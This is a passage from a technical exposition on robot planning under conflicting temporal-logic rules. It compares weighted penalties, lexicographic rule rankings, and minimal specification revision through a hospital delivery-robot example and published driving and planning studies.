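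In both versions, the hospital has explicitly stated a utility, a number for each trace that the planner tries to make as good as possible. This number depends on the whole trace, not just on the robot's current location. Under the reward scheme, a robot at the ward has 5 points if it came through the sterile zone and 6 if it came through the corridor. Under the cost scheme, the planner can attach the step penalties to cells on the map, but not the penalty of 20 for a missed delivery, because that applies only if the robot never delivers.

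Adding up costs works here because the robot stops when it reaches the ward. A robot that patrols forever and crosses the corridor on every round has an infinite total cost, however short each crossing is. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes an earlier method for continuing tasks, which turns each soft rule of the form G φ into a long-run average and adds the averages with weights. But long-run averages ignore any finite number of bad steps, so a robot that spends four steps in the corridor and then stays out forever has an average of zero.

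### Soft goals in classical planning

Classical planning looks for a sequence of actions, each with known effects, that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Its standard language is PDDL, which the International Planning Competition uses to set its problems. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended PDDL with conditions on the whole course of a plan, such as "always", "sometime" and "at most once", and with preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate for a penalty. Unlike LTL, the first version of PDDL3 does not allow temporal operators to be nested and has no "next".

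Each preference has a name, and the expression "is-violated" gives the number of violations under that name. The designer writes a formula for the planner to minimise. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the penalties for three preferences are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6, so the second plan is better.

The number of violations depends on how the designer words the preference. If there is one preference that every tourist should visit Paris, a plan that leaves out thirty tourists has one violation, but if there is a separate preference for each tourist, the same plan has thirty.

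PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan violates a preference, but designers can get a similar effect in two ways. They can attach the preference to an action, so that each use of the action that violates it counts separately. If the hospital attached "the next cell is not in the corridor" to the robot's move action with a penalty of 2, route C's total penalty would be 8, as before. Designers can also use several preferences for one goal. Gerevini and Long do this in a competition problem where trucks buy goods at markets and store them in depots. Each type of goods has three preferences about the amount stored, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8. Storing nothing violates all three, for a total penalty of 30. Storing one, two or three levels violates one preference, for a penalty of 12, 10 or 8 respectively. Storing all four levels incurs no penalty.

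### Compiling soft goals into action costs

In *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, which first appeared in 2009, Keyder and Geffner (2014) proved that any planner that can minimise the total cost of its actions can also handle soft goals, without special machinery. This holds even though soft goals require the planner to decide which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them.

In their model, each soft goal p has a value u(p), and the utility of a plan is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. They convert such a problem into an ordinary one as follows:

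1. Add an action called "end", which costs nothing. None of the original actions can follow it.
2. For each soft goal p, add a new goal p′ that every plan must achieve.
3. Provide two ways to achieve p′ after "end". The action collect(p) is free but requires p to be true. The action forgo(p) requires p to be false and costs u(p).

Every plan in the new problem consists of a plan π for the original problem, then "end", then one "collect" or "forgo" for each soft goal. Its cost is

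cost(π) + Σ u(p) over the soft goals that π misses = Σ u(p) over all soft goals − utility(π)

The sum over all soft goals is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost plan for the new problem contains the highest-utility plan for the original problem.

The hospital's soft goals have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and movement carries no penalty. Option A skips the delivery and incurs a penalty of 4, B incurs 2, and C and D incur 1 each. Each penalty equals 7 minus the option's reward, which is 3 for A, 5 for B, and 6 for C and D.

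The construction assumes that a planner can tell from the final state whether the plan achieved a soft goal. The corridor rule concerns the whole route, so the hospital has to add a fact such as "corridor avoided", which is true at the start and becomes false when the robot enters the corridor. This fact serves the same purpose as the "broken" state in the automaton. In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini extend the compilation to all PDDL3 preferences over the course of a plan. Keyder and Geffner also cover conditions to avoid, by turning a penalty of 10 for a condition into a reward of 10 for its opposite.

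The two approaches were compared on 180 problems from the 2008 competition. Among planners that guarantee an optimal plan, the gain from compiling was small: the best planner built for soft goals solved 71 problems, and the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the compiled versions. One planner, Mips-XXL, did slightly worse on the compiled problems, solving 50 instead of 55. The difference was much larger among planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan. On 110 problems, an ordinary planner called LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, in about 98 cases, while the strongest planner built for soft goals did so in 34.

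### The case for weights and against them

Weights are easy to use because they produce an ordinary optimisation problem. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe weighting as the most common way to prioritise goals in motion planning, although they prefer a strict ranking.

Weights also let the planner trade many small violations against one large one. If the sterile-zone rule always took priority over the corridor rule, the robot would travel through four hundred corridor cells, past sleeping patients, to avoid one sterile step. With weights of 5 per sterile step and 2 per corridor cell, it takes the corridor only if the detour is at most two cells long. If the hospital wants the robot to accept longer detours, it can raise the weight on sterile steps until the trade-off looks right.

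Choosing the right penalties is difficult. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes in its problem definition that each rule comes with a penalty, but people rarely have such numbers ready, and their choices reveal them only slowly. If a hospital manager sends the robot through the sterile zone instead of the four-cell corridor, and weighted penalties explain the choice, the penalty for one sterile step could still be anywhere from zero to four times the penalty for one corridor step.

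Researchers have tried to learn weights from people's preferences instead of asking for the numbers directly. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a version of signal temporal logic that multiplies the robustness of each part of a formula by a weight before taking the minimum. In the hospital example, the sterile route has a robustness of −2 metres and the corridor routes have −1, so the corridor routes are better. If the corridor rule has a weight of 3 and the other rules have a weight of 1, the corridor routes fall to −3 and the sterile route becomes better.

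Halder and colleagues add that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to enter the sterile zone only as a last resort. It tests weights of 5 for the sterile zone and 2 for each corridor cell in a building with a two-cell corridor. The corridor's total is 4, so the robot takes it and the weights seem correct. In the building with the four-cell corridor, the total is 8, so the robot enters the sterile zone even though it could have used the corridor.

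The goods problem shows how a set of penalties can mislead even when it is written out in full. Gerevini and Long chose 12, 10 and 8 to encourage the planner to store as much as possible. But the first level of goods saves 18 points, the second and third save only 2 each, and the fourth saves 8. Storing a second level therefore improves the score little unless the planner can get all the way to four. Gerevini and Long acknowledge a related difficulty with resources such as time or fuel. For a rule always to take priority over fuel use, its weight must exceed the largest possible penalty for fuel use, and the designer may not know how large that could be.

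A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose another building has three routes. The first takes four steps through a sterile zone, the second takes four steps through a quiet corridor, and the third takes three steps through each. The third has fewer sterile steps than the first and fewer corridor steps than the second, so neither beats it on both counts. If an alarm sounds after four steps in either place, the hospital may well want the third route. But if each sterile step has weight a and each corridor step has weight b, the routes total 4a, 4b and 3a + 3b. The smaller of 4a and 4b is never more than 2a + 2b, so the third route never has the lowest total for any positive a and b. Halder and colleagues describe this limitation when they write that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option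 beats on every count.

The weighted Tchebycheff method, which they also list, would still let the hospital choose the third route, because it minimises the largest weighted violation instead of the sum. With equal weights, the third route scores 3 and the other two score 4.

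## Ranked rules: comparing violations in strict order of priority

A hospital that cannot say how many corridor steps are as bad as one sterile step can rank its rules instead. The robot first compares two options on the most important rule. The option that violates that rule less is better, however much it violates the others. If the options tie, the robot compares them on the second rule, and so on down the list. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second if the first letters match. Tůmová and colleagues mention a ranking from fiction, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which let a robot disobey a human's order if a human life is in danger.

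For two violation vectors v and w, with the most important rule in the first position, the definition is:

v is strictly better than w if vᵢ < wᵢ at the first position i where they differ

Suppose the hospital ranks delivery first, the sterile zone second and the corridor third. The vectors are (1,0,0) for waiting (A), (0,1,0) for the sterile route (B), (0,0,4) for the short corridor route (C) and (0,0,6) for the long one (D). The first rule puts A last, because only A fails to deliver. The second puts B behind C and D, and the third puts D behind C. From best to worst, the order is C, D, B, A.

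This comparison can rank any two options whose vectors differ. Like the rule-by-rule comparison without a ranking, it doesn't depend on units.

The hospital could rank its three rules in six ways, but the best option depends only on which rule comes last. The robot can satisfy any two of the rules, so it satisfies the top two and breaks the last as little as possible. If the corridor rule is last, C is best; if the sterile-zone rule is last, B is best; and if delivery is last, the robot waits.

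### One rule at a time

The usual way to find the best option is the preemptive method, which solves one optimisation problem for each rule:

1. Find the smallest possible violation of the top rule. In the hospital this is 0, and B, C and D achieve it.
2. Keep only the options with that value, and find the smallest violation of the second rule among them. This is again 0, and it leaves C and D.
3. Do the same for the third rule. The smallest violation is 4, which leaves C.

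This is easy with four options, but a car has infinitely many trajectories, and each problem after the first has to include the earlier results as constraints. Halder and colleagues point out that these constraints make the later problems harder, so the method requires a lot of computation when there are many rules.

On a map divided into cells, a single search can achieve the same result. Algorithms such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest path through a weighted graph, can add up a vector of weights along each path and compare the totals lexicographically. Reyes Castro and colleagues compare routes this way. But the method needs quantities that add up along the path, and robustness doesn't, because it depends on the worst moment of the whole trajectory.

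Tůmová and colleagues also cite an earlier approach that finds the largest m such that the robot can satisfy the first m rules on the list. For the hospital, m is 2. This approach ignores every rule below the first one broken, even when those rules could help choose between routes. Suppose the hospital uses the yes-or-no measure, so that C and D tie on all three rules, and adds a fourth rule that the side door at junction 1 must stay shut. Lexicographic comparison would then choose D, the only corridor route that doesn't use the side door. The earlier approach would still rate C and D equally, because both satisfy the first two rules and break the third.

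### When weights reproduce a ranking

A weighted sum sometimes gives exactly the same order as a ranking. The hospital's rewards of 4, 2 and 1 did this for three yes-or-no rules. For n such rules, a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ for the i-th rule is enough, since it is one more than all the rewards below it combined. The total reward is then a binary number with one digit for each rule.

The same idea works for counts, provided they have an upper limit. Let mᵢ be the largest possible violation of rule i. The weights are then

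wₙ = 1, and wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁ × (mᵢ₊₁ + 1) for every rule above the last

This is a mixed-radix system, like hours, minutes and seconds. A minute is worth 60 seconds because the seconds digit never goes above 59, and an hour is worth 3,600. In the hospital, the corridor count goes up to 6, so one sterile step needs a weight of 7. The sterile count goes up to 1, so a missed delivery needs a weight of 14. The totals are 4 for C, 6 for D, 7 for B and 14 for A, the same order as before.

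This always works because if two vectors first differ at rule i, the difference there is at least 1 and changes the total by at least wᵢ. The lower rules can change the total by at most the sum of their largest weighted violations, which is exactly wᵢ − 1, so they can never reverse the result.

However, the weights depend on the building. If the only corridor route had ten steps, its total would be 10, and the robot would violate the ranking by taking the sterile route, whose total is 7. The hospital would have to raise the weights to 11 and 22 but could keep the same ranking.

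If there is no upper limit on the number of corridor steps, no fixed weight is large enough. A single number can still represent the ranking, but it has to come from a different formula. For b sterile steps and c corridor steps, one that works is

b + c / (c + 1)

The fraction is always less than 1, so no number of corridor steps can outweigh one sterile step. C gets 0.8, D gets about 0.86 and B gets 1.

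### Why no single number works on a continuum

This trick relies on violations that come in whole steps. Suppose the hospital instead measures time exactly, so that the robot can spend any number of minutes x from 0 to 1 in the sterile zone and any number y from 0 to 1 in the corridor. Less time in the sterile zone is always better, and corridor time only breaks ties. No function can then give each pair (x, y) a real number so that better pairs always have lower numbers. The proof is by contradiction:

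1. Suppose that such a function u exists.
2. For each x, the pair (x, 0) is better than (x, 1), so u(x, 0) is less than u(x, 1). The numbers between these two values form an interval.
3. If x is less than x′, then (x, 1) is better than (x′, 0), because it has less time in the sterile zone. The whole interval for x therefore lies below the interval for x′, and the two don't overlap.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, a fraction of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each value of x has a different one.
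5. But there are only countably many rational numbers, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are uncountably many values of x between 0 and 1. This is a contradiction, so u doesn't exist.

The economist Michael Mandler credits this result to Gérard Debreu, who demonstrated it in 1954. It is easy to overlook because the preferences are complete and transitive, which makes them seem orderly. Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that finance textbooks treated those two properties as sufficient for a utility function.

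A list of numbers can do what one number can't. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that a lexicographically ordered vector of real numbers can represent any transitive ordering of alternatives. For the hospital the violation vector is already such a representation, and it needs only as many numbers as there are rules. (Other preferences can need far more. Varma notes that for some of them even a countably infinite list is too short.)

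The result matters less in software, because a computer stores only finitely many values of x and y, and any finite set of options can be numbered from best to worst. But with exact timings the mixed-radix weights would have to be enormous, so a planner has to use fewer levels for each rule to produce a usable number.

### Packing the rules into one integer

In Halder and colleagues' planner for self-driving cars, designers rank rules written in signal temporal logic, and the planner compares violations in that order. When a rule's robustness is negative, its absolute value measures the violation. The planner is a last resort, used only after the car has failed to find a trajectory that obeys every rule and then failed to repair one that doesn't. A safety operator or verification system should approve the trajectory it proposes. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that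 at least avoids a collision.

Because of Debreu's result, standard software for minimising a single number can't be used with exact lexicographic comparison. Exact comparison is also far too sensitive to small differences on higher-ranked rules. A trajectory with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with costs (3.006, 2), although the difference is negligible on the first rule and large on the second.

They solve both by rounding. For each rule, designers divide the possible violations into intervals, and the planner uses only the interval's number, or level. Level 0 means no violation, and the highest level has no upper limit. The intervals can have different widths. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour might count as the same level, while exceeding it by 10 would be much worse.

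The planner then packs the levels into one integer. A rule with levels from 0 to m gets enough binary digits, or bits, to write m, and the bits for higher-priority rules go further to the left. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle with three rules: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. The highest levels are 1, 6 and 3, so the rules need one, three and two bits. One level of collision adds 32 to the total, one of lost progress adds 4 and one of lane violation adds 1. The mixed-radix weights would be 28, 4 and 1, but rounding up to powers of two lets the computer pack and unpack the levels by shifting bits.

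| Trajectory | What the car does | Levels (collision, progress, lane) | In binary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Passes and returns to its lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| a | Passes but doesn't return | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| c | Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| e | Stays in its lane and makes little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| d | Collides | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

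The planner chooses trajectory b, which has the lowest total.

The lane rule in this example also needed a new measure of robustness. Trajectories a and b stray equally far from the lane, so ordinary robustness gives them the same value, even though only b returns. The new measure is a weighted combination of how far outside the lane the car is and how long it stays there. Designers therefore still have to choose weights within each rule, even though the ranking removes the need for weights between rules.

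### What the rounding changes

The integer represents the rounded ranking exactly, but the rounded ranking can differ from the original. Halder and colleagues distinguish order relaxation, in which a strict preference becomes a tie, from order inversion, in which it is reversed. Trajectories a and c are inverted. In an exact comparison, c ranks higher because it makes more progress. After rounding, both fall into the same progress interval, so a ranks higher under the lane rule.

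The planner therefore avoids Debreu's result by changing the preferences slightly. To measure the effect, the team tested a system simple enough that they could calculate the optimum exactly under both the original and the rounded rankings. A point moves along a line for eight steps, by at most 1.35 units per step. Each step has one rule, and the rules alternate between requiring the point to be below a threshold and requiring it to be at or above one. Rules for earlier steps have higher priority. In one scenario with five violation levels per rule, the rounded ranking led the point to violate the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third rule. The exact optimum couldn't satisfy the third rule. Averaged over the eight rules, the worst-case excess violation was 0.9.

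The team then repeated the test on 10,000 scenarios with random thresholds, and increased the total number of levels from 8 to 160. The average error fell steadily no matter how they divided the levels among the rules. In the first scenario, giving more levels to the high-priority rules worked better when there were fewer than 40 levels in total, and dividing them equally worked better when there were 40 or more.

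These tests measure error against the exact ranking, but rounding is also meant to keep the planner from responding to negligible differences. Narrower intervals bring the planner closer to the exact optimum but make it sensitive to those differences again. A designer who thinks 3.005 and 3.006 are equally bad would want them in the same interval, and would consider some of the measured "error" an improvement.

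### Tests on simulated roads

Halder and colleagues minimise the packed integer with a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. It randomly varies a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, simulates the results and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with lower integers. It then repeats this with smaller changes.

On the same 10,000 scenarios, an earlier version of the solver found the best possible total in 63 per cent of cases. The improved version found a lower total than the earlier one in 28.9 per cent of cases and a higher total in 4 per cent. The average gap to the optimum fell from 4.13 to 0.26 per cent. This gap understates mistakes on low-priority rules, because they barely change the packed integer.

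The driving tests used twelve ranked rules and 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. The car's physical limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Staying in the lane is sixth, and keeping to the schedule is last. The first two rules are yes-or-no and the other ten have levels from 0 to 31, so the packed integer needs 52 bits.

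At a busy intersection, the car moved right to let an ambulance pass and then returned to its lane. It was about to turn left when another driver cut in, so it braked hard and followed that driver.

The preemptive method did worse, failing to find a solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest, its solutions were about as good, but it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds with the packed integer. The failures are partly due to its implementation. A best option always exists when each rule has finitely many levels, but the solver enforced the earlier results by discarding every sample that didn't match them, and sometimes none were left.

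The team also minimised the packed integer with five other solvers, each tuned on 150 of the scenarios to beat the team's own. The team's solver matched or beat random sampling in 93.1 per cent of scenarios, and the strongest competitor, a planner called Frenetix, in 74.2 per cent.

So far the planner has run only in simulation. The simulated car updates its plan every 0.2 seconds, but planning takes 0.38 seconds, so the software would have to be faster to run at that rate on a real road.

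The choice of levels also has consequences that the tests don't examine. Because the collision rule is yes-or-no, a light scrape and a crash at full speed count as the same violation. If every available trajectory involves a collision, they tie on that rule, and the planner chooses among them using the ambulance rule and the others below it. Halder and colleagues mention that designers could use more levels here.

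### Trivial gains and large losses

The main objection to strict priority is that a tiny improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. Suppose the hospital replaces its first rule with a deadline of three steps and counts how late the robot is. B takes four steps through the sterile zone, so it is one step late. C takes six and is three late, and D takes nine and is six late. B is now the best option because it is two steps faster than C, even though it enters the sterile zone. The robot would make the same choice to save a hundredth of a second if the hospital measured time that finely.

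One reply to this objection is to round the delays. The hospital could treat a delay of one to three steps as level 1, four to ten steps as level 2, and anything longer as level 3. B and C then tie on lateness, and the sterile-zone rule makes C the best option.

But any fixed threshold still separates some pairs of nearly identical delays. If the short corridor route were one step longer, C would be four steps late and fall into level 2, and the robot would again choose the route through the sterile zone.

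A tolerance band avoids this by looking at the difference between two options instead of sorting each one into a level. The hospital could say, for example, that delays within two steps of each other count as equal. Unfortunately, this can make preferences go round in a circle. Consider three routes in another building:

| Route | Steps late | Sterile steps |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 1 |
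| R | 5 | 0 |

Q is better than P, because their delays count as equal and Q has fewer sterile steps. R is better than Q for the same reason. But P is better than R, because R is four steps later than P. No utility function can represent these preferences, because they form a cycle.

The preemptive method can still use a tolerance if it measures every delay from the shortest one available. It would keep P and Q, whose delays are within two steps of the shortest, and then choose Q because it has only one sterile step. But the choice then depends on which other routes are open. If a cleaner blocks P, the shortest delay becomes three steps, so the method keeps Q and R and chooses R, even though the robot wasn't going to take P. Fixed levels avoid this because each route's level is independent of the others, but the hospital then has to accept jumps at the thresholds.

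Another option is to use strict priority only between rules that need it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give each rule both a priority and a weight. The planner adds up the weighted violations within each priority class and compares the totals lexicographically. Their sampling-based planner builds its map incrementally, like that of Reyes Castro and colleagues, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of samples.

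With classes, the hospital could put its original delivery rule in the top class and the other two rules in the class below, keeping the weights of 5 for a sterile step and 2 for a corridor step. The robot then delivers through the sterile zone, because B has the lowest total in the lower class. A missed delivery is still worse than any combination of the other violations. Because the lower-class total never exceeds 12 on the hospital's map, a single weighted sum with a weight of 13 for a missed delivery would give the same ranking.

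## Changing the specification so that it can be satisfied

The hospital could change its rules instead of scoring violations. It would look for a specification close to the original that the robot can satisfy, and require the robot to satisfy it in full. For example, it could replace "never enter the quiet corridor" with "never spend more than four steps in a row there".

### Finding the rules that conflict

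The hospital first has to find out which rules conflict, and the map may not show this. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) describes a robot that must visit three areas in turn and then return to its starting area without passing through the first of the three again. A slow robot can do this, but a fast one follows its planned path less closely, so the planner adds a safety margin around the first area, and the margin blocks the way back. The user sees only the original map and can't tell why the task failed.

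Software can find a minimal core by leaving out one rule at a time. If the remaining rules still can't be satisfied together, it discards the rule it left out. Otherwise, it puts that rule back. Once it has tried every rule, the ones that remain form a minimal core.

Suppose the hospital's rules are F d, G ¬s, G ¬q and the second manager's rule, F q. If the software tries removing them in that order, it discards F d and G ¬s and ends with G ¬q and F q. If it starts with F q, it ends with the other three. The specification therefore has two cores. If the hospital sees only the core containing G ¬q and F q, and drops F q, it still has no plan. Dropping G ¬q resolves both conflicts, because the robot can then deliver through the corridor.

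Many users can't read temporal logic, so they also need the explanation in ordinary language. In *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Raman, Lignos and colleagues describe a system that accepts commands in natural language and either builds a controller or tells the user what the robot cannot achieve.

### The fewest deletions

A core narrows down the rules that could change, but it doesn't show how to change them. Fainekos posed this problem for LTL in 2011, and Kim and colleagues studied it for automata. They call it minimal revision.

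Each transition in an automaton has a condition, such as "s is false and q is false". A revision can delete parts of these conditions, but it can't add anything to them or change the automaton's states. Adding "or the robot is in the lift" would also loosen a condition, but it would bring in something the user never mentioned. The closest revision has the fewest deletions, where deleting the same part from two transitions counts as two deletions.

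The hospital's automaton stays in "pending" while d, s and q are all false. It moves to "delivered" when d is true and the other two are false. One deletion is enough to permit any of the four options:

| Deletion | Option it permits | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "d is true", from the move to "delivered" | A: wait | 1 |
| "s is false", from the loop at "pending" | B: sterile zone | 1 |
| "q is false", from the loop at "pending" | C and D: corridor | 1 |

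All three revisions are equally close, so the method gives the hospital no reason to prefer one over another. C and D share a revision because the automaton can follow the loop any number of times once the condition is gone. The corridor revision keeps part of the rule, since the robot must still stay out of the corridor after it delivers.

The closest revision can also defeat the purpose of a task. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, a system must put object 2 in a location after object 1, perhaps to stack it on top. A second rule keeps object 1 out until object 2 arrives. Moving the objects in together would satisfy both rules, but the system can move only one at a time. The software's suggested revision drops the requirement that object 1 get there.

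### Why minimal revision is hard

A single deletion from the specification can permit forbidden steps throughout the product automaton, but it counts only once toward the size of the revision. The further deletions needed from a given point therefore depend on those already made along the way. This means that finding the smallest revision is not an ordinary shortest-path problem, as it would be if each forbidden step counted separately.

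Kim and colleagues prove that minimal revision is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a path. In 3-SAT, one must give each of n variables the value true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause is a choice of three conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is false". The translation works as follows:

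1. For each variable, the path must cross one of two missing edges, one for "true" and one for "false". Adding either edge costs 1.
2. For each clause, the path must cross one of three missing edges, one for each condition.
3. Adding the edge for a variable's value also adds, for free, the edges for every clause condition that this value meets.

A path that costs n exists exactly when some choice of values makes every clause hold.

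Kim and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on Dijkstra's algorithm. For each state of the product, it keeps only the smallest set of deletions found so far. This can go wrong when a larger set would have been more useful later. In their example, the route forks at every stage. One branch always needs the same two deletions, and the other needs one new deletion each time. The algorithm keeps choosing the single new deletion, so after 100 forks it has made 101 deletions when three would have been enough. They prove that it makes at most twice the minimum number of deletions on a special class of graphs without cycles, but no such limit holds in general.

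The approximation did much better on random problems. With products of 529 states, it solved all 200 cases, taking 1.9 seconds on average, while an exhaustive search finished only 137 within eight hours. The approximation found the minimum in all 137. But those were probably the easier cases, since none of the exhaustive search's solutions needed more than five deletions, while the approximation made up to 30 in the full set.

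The result can also be hard to interpret. For a robot that gathers data at three places and uploads it, the software took more than 15 minutes and suggested removing "g₃", the third gathering place. The specification mentions g₃ many times, so the team had to modify their translation software to find out which mentions the suggestion referred to.

### Paying to skip or substitute events

Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, avoid the hardness by penalizing each departure from the specification separately. In their example, a robot must not go on the carpets until it reaches a pair of slippers, but it has to cross a carpet to reach them. The user sets a penalty of 1 for crossing a carpet and 10 for not reaching the slippers, so the robot crosses the carpet.

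The method compares what the robot does with what it could have done to satisfy the formula. For a finite trace w and a formula φ, the distance to satisfaction is

dist(w, φ) = the minimum of Σ η(wᵢ, uᵢ), over every trace u of the same length that satisfies φ

Here η is the penalty for having the facts wᵢ where the formula needed uᵢ. It can be the sum or the maximum of the penalties for the propositions on which wᵢ and uᵢ differ. The sum suits independent tasks, while the maximum suits tasks that depend on each other, where missing several is no worse than missing the most important one.

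The planner builds a weighted automaton that reads both traces at once, following u while the robot produces w. It then combines this automaton with the map and searches for the path with the lowest total weight. This takes polynomial time because the weights add up along the path.

The method accepts only formulas that a finite trace can satisfy regardless of what follows, so the hospital would have to write its rules as (¬s ∧ ¬q) U d, which tells the robot to stay out of both places until the delivery. Suppose it sets penalties of 20 for d, 5 for s and 2 for q. By the paper's definition, a trace gains a new entry only when the facts change, so an unbroken stay in the corridor counts once. A then has a penalty of 20, B has 5, and C and D both have 2. The robot therefore uses the corridor, but it would have taken the sterile route if the same penalties applied at each step.

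Lahijanian and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated car-like robot in an office building with five places to visit, two of them behind closed doors. When told to visit all five in order, the robot skipped the two it couldn't reach. The penalties for skipping them were 1 and 3, so the plan's distance from satisfying the specification was 4. Planning took 4.1 seconds on average over 50 runs. A second task offered a choice between two pairs of places, each with one behind a closed door. The robot chose the pair whose unreachable place had the lower penalty.

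In a second set of tests, the robot didn't know that the doors were closed. Whenever it detected a closed door, it stopped and made a new plan. For the task with five places, planning took 23 seconds in total.

### One framework for several kinds of edit

*Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile, 2021) describes a planner that lets users set penalties for changing whole groups of events. For example, a user could penalize replacing one time unit in one region with two in another. The planner searches a three-way product of the map, the specification and the permitted changes.

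They prove that several existing problems are special cases of theirs, including minimum violation, extending deadlines, and substituting one event for another. In minimum violation, the only permitted edit is to delete a step for a fixed penalty, as in the level of unsafety. They call substitution "minimum revision", but their version penalizes every substitution, whereas Kim and colleagues penalize a deletion only once.

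A three-way product can become very large. *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) combines only the specification and the permitted edits, in a "relaxed specification" automaton that doesn't include the map. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, search this automaton and the map together, creating combined states only as they reach them. One of their examples is a shopping trip. Buying bread at a bakery instead of the supermarket has a penalty of 5, buying ice cream at another shop has a penalty of 7, and leaving out the ice cream has a penalty of 12. The planner minimises

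path length + λ × total penalty

where λ sets how much a penalty counts against distance. A\* search explores partial paths in order of their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete path it finds is the cheapest. The 2025 planner estimates the remaining cost as γ times the distance to acceptance in the relaxed automaton, which takes only milliseconds to prepare because it ignores the map. A larger γ usually makes the search faster, but it can make the estimate too high and the path longer than necessary. Users have to find a suitable γ by trial.

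The team tested the planner on a New York road network with 378,040 nodes, with λ set to 1 and penalties of 3 and 5. The baseline is the same search with an estimate of zero, which always finds the cheapest path:

| Task, with relaxations allowed | γ | Baseline time | Planner's time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stops in order | 27,000 | 147 s | 114 s | None |
| A choice between two groups of stops | 500 | 234 s | 68 s | 0.1% |
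| The same | 800 | 234 s | 45 s | 32% |
| Several sequences of stops | 2,000 | 2,957 s | 521 s | 21% |
| The same | 5,000 | 2,957 s | 270 s | 21% |

In a separate test on a 100-by-100 grid, the cost stayed within about 1.5 times the minimum as γ varied from 0 to 30,000. The team observed this on one task and left a proof to future work.

Path costs on the road network are nearly all distance. The minimum costs range from about 22,700 to 78,200, so penalties of 3 and 5 barely affect them, and the table is weak evidence of how well the planner chooses relaxations. A smaller test on a 20-by-20 grid is more informative. The robot could replace a missing stop with either of two others, for a penalty of 3 or 5. In one layout, the planner found the best plan in 93 per cent less time than the baseline. In another, it chose the substitute with the higher penalty, and the plan's total cost was 16 above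 the minimum.

The formula also allows the robot to relax a task unnecessarily, although the team intends it to do so only when it has to. Following the original task carries no penalty, but with λ = 1, going to the bakery lowers the total whenever it saves more than five units of distance, even if the supermarket has bread.

### Revising the hospital's corridor rule

In LTL, the hospital's new corridor rule is

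G ¬(q ∧ X q ∧ X X q ∧ X X X q ∧ X X X X q)

The revised specification forbids five corridor steps in a row. The automaton now has to count steps, so it needs ten states instead of two, and the product has 110 pairs. The standard planner finds C, the only option that satisfies every rule.

A minimum-violation planner that ranks the corridor rule last also chooses C, but the two approaches respond differently when the building changes. If someone locks the side door at junction 1, the minimum-violation planner switches to D. The planner with the revised rule reports failure, because D takes six steps and nobody has approved that many. If the hospital instead opens a two-cell corridor, the minimum-violation planner takes it. The revised rule allows both two and four steps, so a planner that only satisfies rules might still use the longer corridor.

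### The exchange rate returns

The hospital could find the limit of four by starting at zero and raising the limit until a plan exists. This limit equals the fewest corridor steps the robot can take to deliver while obeying the other two rules. The hospital could instead allow one sterile step, which leads to B, or drop the delivery rule, which leads to A. Choosing among these revisions requires the same comparison as before. With the penalties the hospital used in its weighted sum, allowing one sterile step has the lowest total penalty, so the robot takes the sterile route.

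This is true of any method that minimises the cost of edits. Let c(ψ) be the cost of changing the original specification into ψ. Define the violation of a trace τ as

v(τ) = the minimum of c(ψ), over every permitted revision ψ that τ satisfies

The minimum cost of a revision that the robot can satisfy equals the smallest v(τ) among its available traces. Any available trace that satisfies a minimum-cost revision therefore minimizes v among them. Revision is thus minimum-violation planning with v as the measure of violation and the edit costs as the weights.

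But the software can show possible revisions to a person before the robot acts, instead of choosing one itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that the robot propose several feasible plans close to the user's intent and let the user decide. The hospital's software could offer three plans: no delivery, one sterile step, or four corridor steps. It could leave out D, which is strictly worse than C. The manager would then choose for this building and this delivery, without having to set a general rule for how many corridor steps are equivalent to one sterile step.

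A manager who approves a revision approves everything it allows. Kim and colleagues' deletion lets the robot enter the corridor before it delivers, so approving that deletion means approving both C and D, whereas the four-step limit rules out D.

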